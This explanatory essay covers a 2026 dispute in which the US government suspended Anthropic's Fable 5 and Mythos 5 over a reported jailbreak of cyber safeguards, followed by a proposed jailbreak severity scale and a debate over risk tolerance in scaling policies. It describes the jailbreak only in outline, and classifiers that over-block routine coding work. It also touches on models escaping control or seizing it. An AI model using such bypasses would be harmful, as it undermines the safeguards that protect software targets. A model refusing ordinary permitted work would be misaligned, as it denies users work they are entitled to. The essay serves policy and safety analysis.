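At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a government license before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including foreign employees of Anthropic in the United States. The order did not forbid use by Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

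Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption included foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but did not cover Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1. Anthropic continued to limit Mythos 5 to approved US organizations while it discussed wider access with the government.

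### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic objected on the night of the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it described the finding as narrow and the exposed software flaws as minor and previously known. It argued that if every developer had to recall a widely used model over such a finding, new releases would essentially stop. At launch, it had warned that people would find some jailbreaks, because no developer seemed able to prevent them all.

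By this argument, Amazon's finding did not contradict what Anthropic had relied on when it released the model. Anthropic had aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to carry out, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. To investigate attacks, it required Fable customers' data to be kept for 30 days, which some customers disliked.

Anthropic later published its test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's June 12 statement did not mention. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

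Fable 5 had blocked such ordinary work because of what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A jailbreak can therefore unlock some of these requests without unlocking anything dangerous. Anthropic placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 in this minor category.

This is strong evidence that the bypass added little risk, although most of it came from Anthropic, which wanted its product available again. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. According to Anthropic, government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also agreed that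 both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

### The government's position

Sacks disputed that the bypass was minor. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and he argued that bypassing the guardrails on a cyberweapon almost had to be serious. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

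Anthropic assessed the help that the bypass had unlocked, while the administration emphasized the abilities that the safeguards restricted. A minor bypass is more serious on a more dangerous model if someone can extend it. But Anthropic found no sign in its tests that this technique unlocked Fable's unusual abilities, and the government published no evidence that it did.

According to Dawn, Lutnick's letter instead cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg's report on the letter, republished by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary.

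Officials may also have had reasons unrelated to the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak with the company. Herrera and Nolan report that the government had approved 111 organizations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. They also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release.

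The government's treatment of Mythos 5 fits these wider concerns. Mythos 5 users already had permission to go beyond Fable's cyber restrictions, so a bypass of those restrictions was little reason to cut them off. The government still included Mythos 5 in the order, then restored access first for organizations it trusted, which makes sense if its main concern was who had access.

### Authority, standard and evidence

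The government revoked the permission, and Anthropic carried out the suspension. The government acted under export law because it had no ordinary process for recalling an AI model. Mayer Brown calls this use of export powers unprecedented. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls when no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly points out that a Fable user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order on June 23.

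Nobody outside the government could tell what standard Anthropic had to meet. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evidence, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked whether the department had tested other models in the same way.

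Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible at present. The final conditions reported by Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* set no measurable level of resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

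Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked over 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported. It blocked harmless requests more often too, and sent some routine coding and debugging to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic was right that the technique unlocked only ordinary defensive work, the classifier did little to reduce danger and made the product worse for legitimate users. It may still have helped persuade the government to withdraw the export controls, although Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes led to that decision.

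A brief suspension on June 12 would have been easier to defend than one of nearly three weeks. Officials had an alarming report about a model whose maker had called its abilities dangerous, and they could not yet know how far the bypass extended. But the longer the suspension lasted, the more they needed evidence that this model gave attackers something other models did not. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a law requiring the process to be transparent and based on technical facts.

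Anthropic did not take Fable 5 offline until the government ordered it to impose restrictions, which is less reassuring for anyone who hopes that developers will revoke permission themselves. The company's judgment of the bypass was probably right, but it had published no threshold that outsiders could use to check that judgment, or to tell how much worse a jailbreak would have had to be for the company to act.

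### A shared scale for jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to grade jailbreaks. In an early draft, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's initial level depends on the sum of its scores on four measures.

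| Measure | What it assesses | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Widely available tools can already do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | It works on only one software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts |
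| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Reviewers may raise the initial level but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak cannot be fixed quickly, becomes more dangerous when combined with another flaw, or has exposed a new and critical weakness in widely used software. This rule protects against a formula that underestimates the danger and limits a developer's ability to argue for a lower score.

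A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further calculation. Based on Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's finding would probably score zero. Anthropic had a clear interest in a scale that would support its position, but comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is reasonable. Amazon's participation also gives the partners some protection against a one-sided standard.

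The comparison with other tools changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that lets a model find it today scores zero, because every scanner detects it.

When several companies' models share a weakness, each company can point to the others' models and score a jailbreak of its own at zero, on the grounds that it adds no risk. Other tests of marginal risk have the same problem. A shared scale for jailbreaks could include a second score that measures added risk against what was available in a fixed year, as the ASL-3 standard did with 2023. Governments could then see the total risk the industry has added since that year.

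The draft is also more useful for describing a jailbreak than for deciding when to suspend a model. For the most severe jailbreaks (CJS-4), such as one that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It has created a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But it has not promised to take the model offline, even though a deeper flaw in its safeguards can take weeks or months to repair. A rule requiring suspension at CJS-4 unless a restriction had already contained the danger would fill this gap.

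Anthropic has since used the scale's language in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, which reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This is limited reassurance, because the statement would still be true if the model had a jailbreak one level lower.

Anthropic has also relaxed one of the restrictions at the center of the June dispute. Claude Opus 5, released six weeks after the directive, lets every user search source code for flaws but still blocks searches of compiled programs, a method attackers use more often. Fable 5.1 does the same, although its underlying model is at least as capable in cybersecurity as Mythos 5. This suggests that the company considers searching source code safe enough for the public, and that the original block was part of a safety margin it could reduce.

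### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could disable Fable 5 within five hours because customers used it through systems the company controlled. A developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights or someone steals them. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, quoted by Harvard Law Review, calls the weights "the actual technology item itself". The developer can stop offering downloads and release a safer version, but it cannot delete existing copies or make the people who have them install the update.

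Publishing a model's weights can give attackers much longer to use a bypass. Suppose a model is useful to attackers for 600 days and someone finds a serious bypass on day 100. If the developer controls access and repairs the safeguards in five days, attackers can use the bypass for only those five days. If the weights are published, they can use it for the remaining 500. Attackers with the weights may not need a bypass at all, because they can remove the refusal training themselves.

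Suspending the official service after a model is stolen may make matters worse, because people who use the model to find and repair software flaws lose access while the thief keeps a working copy. The developer can still warn likely targets, help them strengthen their defenses and ask hosting companies to shut down any copies they find, but these steps don't restore control over the model.

A developer that hosts its model can suspend access, but it cannot retrieve attack code that users have already obtained. It also cannot undo distillation, in which someone trains another model on a large number of the first model's answers. Suspension limits only future access, so it works best when the developer detects misuse early.

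A developer that publishes weights gives up the chance to correct a mistaken judgment about its safeguards. It should therefore require stronger evidence before release than it would for a hosted model with the same abilities. It also cannot count rapid response as a safeguard.

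## Whether exchanging safeguards for deployment is acceptable

A developer that waits for its safeguards, and withdraws a model when they fail, still exposes people to some danger with every release. Most of those people never agreed to it. The case for allowing the release anyway has four premises:

1. Advanced AI brings large benefits.
2. Nobody can have those benefits without some risk.
3. With the safeguards in place, the remaining risk is low enough.
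4. The people exposed to the risk gain from the release or have a say in it.

### Benefits and unavoidable risk

Few critics deny the first premise, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. A developer that withholds a model for three months deprives the public of only three months of its benefits. Customers also have an older model in the meantime, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. A company that counts only the risk its model adds beyond existing tools should also count only the benefit it adds beyond them.

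That difference can still be large. If a new model would save 3,000 more lives a year than its predecessor (an invented figure), a three-month delay would result in 750 more deaths. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much safer the model becomes in those three months.

The second premise is true but weak. A ban on every act that might hurt someone would end driving and surgery. But that doesn't make any particular risk unavoidable, because a company can decline to release a model. Developers often answer that rivals will create the danger anyway, but this excuses at most the part of the risk that rivals would create.

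### Campos's criticism

The third premise requires someone to decide what "low enough" means. Simeon Campos, who was then working on AI standards with European and international bodies, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the company policies had skipped this step.

In ordinary risk management, the people running a project first state the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. They then list the threats, estimate each one, reduce those that exceed the limit, monitor the result and report to the people at risk. Campos took this sequence from general practice and from ISO 31000, an international standard that, he conceded, many specialists consider weak.

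The company policies started from capabilities instead. One proposed threshold was a model that would let most people with a life sciences degree develop a biological weapon about as well as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked why the threshold should be most people, and whether 10 percent would be acceptable. Nobody can answer without a limit on risk, such as "at most a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity". Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive by itself outside the company's control, which could mean a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. If a model did survive this way, outsiders could not tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky.

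Campos also asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Their estimates were several times higher than 1 percent, reaching as high as 5 percent. An informal poll of acquaintances is poor evidence, and Anthropic has offered models under ASL-3 since May 2025 without a catastrophe. But even at 5 percent a year, the chance of avoiding extinction for 18 months is about 93 percent, so the record so far does little to show who is right.

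He proposed a better poll, in which an independent body would choose a panel of forecasters, risk specialists and AI experts with no conflicts of interest. The panel would estimate the yearly chance that China, Russia or another named state would steal an ASL-3 model, and then the chance that the stolen copy would leak or help someone build a weapon. The method would be public.

One objection is that the panel would be making numbers up. Karnofsky pointed out that a nuclear risk assessment covers a limited set of failures that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. The dangers of AI are much more varied, and in 2024 there were no past cases from which to calculate frequencies. Campos had anticipated this objection, noting that nuclear analysts in the 1970s also had very few accidents to count and learned by trying.

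The precedent supports him only in part. Engineers could calculate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but an AI model has no comparable parts. Even for reactors, the first major attempt at such a calculation, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, drew so much criticism that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island followed two months later. Still, the study gave its reasoning and numbers, so critics could find its mistakes, which they can't do when a risk is only described as "unlikely".

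Anthropic's recent reports show how hard verbal ratings are to use. In February 2026 the company called the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written with access to some unpublished material, concluded that the company had not adequately supported this rating. That is a criticism of the company's argument, and the rating may still be correct. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

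### The 2023 replies

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, published *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) 11 days before Campos's essay. He argued that anyone who wants a pause in AI development must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should get it written into the policies. Under his proposal, developers would pause when their models reached certain capabilities and resume when they met safety targets, and governments would then make the policies binding.

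Hubinger accepted that nobody knew what evidence would demonstrate the safety of models that might be able to seize control from humans. He wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap, which researchers would later fill with tests of how a model works internally. A developer that could not pass these tests would have to move people from building larger models to understanding the ones it had.

On this view, the first thresholds can be rough because governments will improve them. A commenter under Campos's essay made the same argument, agreeing that the policies were insufficient but expecting that making them law would ease the way for stricter rules. The commenter thought Campos's objection assumed that AI would advance too quickly for anyone to get a second chance. Campos had asked for an example of any industry that had strengthened its safety framework this way within five years. He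 could think of aviation, but it had taken decades and many crashes.

In *We're not ready* (2023), Karnofsky conceded that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a global pause on AI development and lift it only when developers could go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk. He thought development might then stop and start for decades. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at more than 10 percent if companies built sufficiently advanced AI soon, on roughly the course they were then following.

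He nevertheless supported the company policies as a compromise, partly because he feared a badly designed pause. For example, a temporary ban on large training runs might leave researchers free to improve chips and algorithms, and progress could be extremely fast once the ban ended. He also worried that governments might mistake the policies for sufficient protection, so he wrote plainly that regulation was still necessary. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, another defense of the policies, also argued that they could not replace regulation, but said that they created urgency and made a pause more likely.

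None of these replies establishes the third premise. Hubinger and Karnofsky argued that the policies were better than the available alternatives, and Campos argued that the policies did not show the risk to be acceptable. Both claims can be true. The disagreement was about whether weak policies would lead to strong laws or replace them.

Hubinger has since revised his view most clearly. In 2026 he wrote that his argument had always depended on the policies becoming regulation, that this was now extremely unlikely, and that people should give the argument less weight. At the start of 2025, a reader's review below his original post had similarly called the title wrong for voluntary policies and roughly right for ones backed by international regulation.

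Karnofsky still thinks regulation is necessary, but he no longer thinks a company should choose its safeguards by working out what would keep the risk low. He now prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and considers the two approaches incompatible. This takes him further from Campos, who does not appear to have changed his position. However, Anthropic has adopted something close to Campos's proposal that each company publish, alongside its own promises, the measures it believes would be sufficient, so that regulators could require them. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes separate recommendations for the whole industry, though without a numerical limit on risk.

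### A fixed limit and a duty to reduce risk

The kind of risk limit Campos wants gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once it is below the limit. If the limit is 1 percent and a model carries a risk of 0.8 percent, the company can ignore a cheap safeguard that would halve the risk.

British safety law adds a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, often called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In a prosecution under the main workplace safety statute, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

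This duty has the opposite weakness, since it alone would let a company go ahead with a 3 percent risk after taking every practicable precaution. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore combines the two in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these, the company must keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For a single accident that kills 50 people or more, it suggests a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. A model with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing such an accident would pose five times that risk.

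The duty to reduce risk is demanding when the possible harm is catastrophic. Suppose a release has a 0.1 percent chance of leading to 10 million deaths, and another safeguard would lower this to 0.09 percent. The safeguard would prevent 1,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US agencies use, that is worth $10 billion, and under ALARP the company would have to install the safeguard even if it cost somewhat more.

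Among the developers' own rules, the Seoul commitments resemble a limit on risk, though each company sets its own limit. OpenAI's promise to have risks "sufficiently minimized" is closer to a duty to reduce them. A rule that combined a limit with a duty to reduce risk would need a numerical limit and someone outside the company to judge what is practicable.

### Consent and fair distribution

Imposing even a small risk on someone can be wrong. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objected to the usual method of subtracting total risks from total benefits, because it lets a large gain for one group justify danger to another. He proposed that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override it. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable, in his view, only if it is part of a fair social system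 of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Driving can satisfy this test because each driver endangers the others and gains from being allowed to drive. The system becomes less fair when some people bear the danger without this benefit, such as a child who lives beside a busy road.

AI meets the test better for some people than for others. A patient whose doctor uses a model to find a better treatment is exposed to the risk of a biological attack but also benefits from AI. A farmer who never uses AI bears a similar risk and may gain little. Shareholders gain far more than either. Defenders can reply that medical research and economic growth eventually reach nearly everyone. That prediction is plausible, but it depends on how society distributes the gains, which a developer's safeguards do not affect.

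Consent is an even harder problem because a pandemic would kill not only customers who had accepted a company's terms but also people who had never heard of the company. Asking everyone is impossible, and giving each person a veto would forbid almost everything. Instead of a veto, Hansson's test requires that the system as a whole be fair to each person.

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick similarly defends judging a risky policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer. A vaccination program can be justified to every child if it improves every child's chances, even though it will almost certainly harm a few. An AI release that improved everybody's prospects would pass the same test. But people disagree about what counts as an improvement. One reader of *We're not ready* would rather die without longevity treatments developed by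 AI than have the next generation face a risk of extinction, but someone with a fatal illness might well choose differently.

Political consent is the most practical substitute. A legislature can authorize a risk on behalf of people who disagree about it, if they can argue against it beforehand and vote the government out afterward. Laws that mostly require companies to follow their own frameworks provide only a small part of this consent. The fourth premise is the weakest because, although many people will probably gain, hardly anyone outside the companies has had a say in how much risk is acceptable.

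### Accumulated risk

The combined risk of many releases may be unacceptable even if the risk of each one is acceptable. If a developer makes 20 independent releases, each with a 0.1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2 percent. If 12 developers each do the same, the chance across all 240 releases rises to about 21 percent. To keep that chance at 1 percent, each release would have to carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 24,000.

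The releases may not be independent. If every model shares one hidden flaw that would cause a catastrophe in all of them or in none, 20 releases could carry a total risk as low as 0.1 percent. But developers can also share a mistake in their estimates. If the true risk per release is ten times what they believe, 20 independent releases carry a total risk of about 18 percent.

Twenty releases may be unacceptable together even if each does more good than harm on average. A defender can reply that benefits accumulate along with risks, but each new model mostly replaces the last, so their benefits don't fully add up. People can also reasonably refuse a larger chance of an irreversible loss even when the reward grows in proportion. Someone might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death for a large reward but refuse a 1 in 50 chance for 20 times as much, because they couldn't use the reward if they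 died.

The same calculation applies to nuclear power. Campos cites a US requirement that reactors be designed to suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. If 100 reactors only just met this requirement, the chance of at least one such accident in 40 years would be about 33 percent. Campos also reports that the best operating plants achieve a rate of about once in a million years. At that rate, the chance for 100 reactors over the same period would be about 0.4 percent.

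To limit the total, somebody has to set a budget for the whole industry and divide it among developers. A company can set a budget for its own models, but it can't stop a competitor from using up the rest.

### Licensing in other industries

| | Who sets the tolerance | Who must prove safety | Who profits | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Regulator | Manufacturer and airline | Manufacturer and airline | Mainly people who choose to fly |
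| Medicines | Regulator, drug by drug | Drug company | Drug company | Mainly patients who hope to benefit |
| Nuclear power | Regulator | Plant operator | Plant operator | Workers and people living nearby |
| Advanced AI | Mostly the developer | The developer, mostly to itself | The developer | Potentially anyone |

In all four industries, the company that wants permission also profits from it, so profit alone does not make the exchange unacceptable. But in aviation, medicines and nuclear power, an outside party decides how much danger the company may impose and whether it has proved its case.

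Aviation regulators come closest to Campos's ideal. They generally require that any failure capable of destroying an airliner have no more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight hour. But a strict limit is of little use without independent checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

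Drug approval partly answers Campos, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs without applying one numerical limit to all of them. It accepts side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill. As Karnofsky notes, approval generally depends on studies that measure a drug's benefits and side effects against indicators chosen in advance. A regulator can therefore do without a universal limit if it has good evidence and can refuse approval. Drug companies also begin by testing on small groups of consenting volunteers. A staged release of an AI model limits exposure in a similar way, but only if the danger appears while few people have access.

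Karnofsky warned in 2024 that AI could take decades to reach the maturity of these industries. He saw little appeal in waiting for mature rules before regulating, or in stopping development until they exist. He suggested starting with modest laws, such as requirements for outside audits, and with institutes that could publish advice before they had power to enforce it. His argument is a fair reason to start with imperfect rules, but a poor reason to let companies keep setting their own risk tolerance, because a regulator can also learn by trial and error. He has since described Anthropic's recommendations for the industry as inspired by the FDA, with developers free to choose how they argue that the risk is low.

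The harm done by trial and error also differs between industries. The aviation industry learned from crashes that killed hundreds of people at a time, but an AI catastrophe could kill far more before anyone learned from it.

### Conditions for accepting the exchange

Campos would need a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and credible estimates that the model's risk is below it. The company would have to search systematically for dangers that its thresholds don't cover and tell the people at risk what it found. It also could not exempt itself on the grounds that its competitors are worse. No current release meets all these conditions.

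Hubinger thought a developer could resume once it met the safety targets for its model's capabilities, preferably under rules that governments imposed on everyone. A model capable of seizing control would have to pass a test based on a deep understanding of how the model works. People who want a permanent stop would not accept any exchange of safeguards for deployment, but he suggested that they could pursue their aim through thresholds that are practically impossible to meet.

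Karnofsky's view in *We're not ready* was that, under ideal conditions, further development would be allowed only if the risk of catastrophe was negligible. He now accepts that a company may proceed at higher risk if its rivals would continue anyway and it reports the risk openly. He would not want Anthropic to do this if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible.

Someone who judges releases only by their consequences would accept one that does more good than harm compared with waiting, counting the accumulated risk and any releases by rivals that it provokes. Hansson's condition is stricter. Even if the total is favorable, the people who bear the risk would have to benefit from a fair system, so a developer might need to share its gains more widely, insure against the harm it could cause and submit to a public authority that can block a release.
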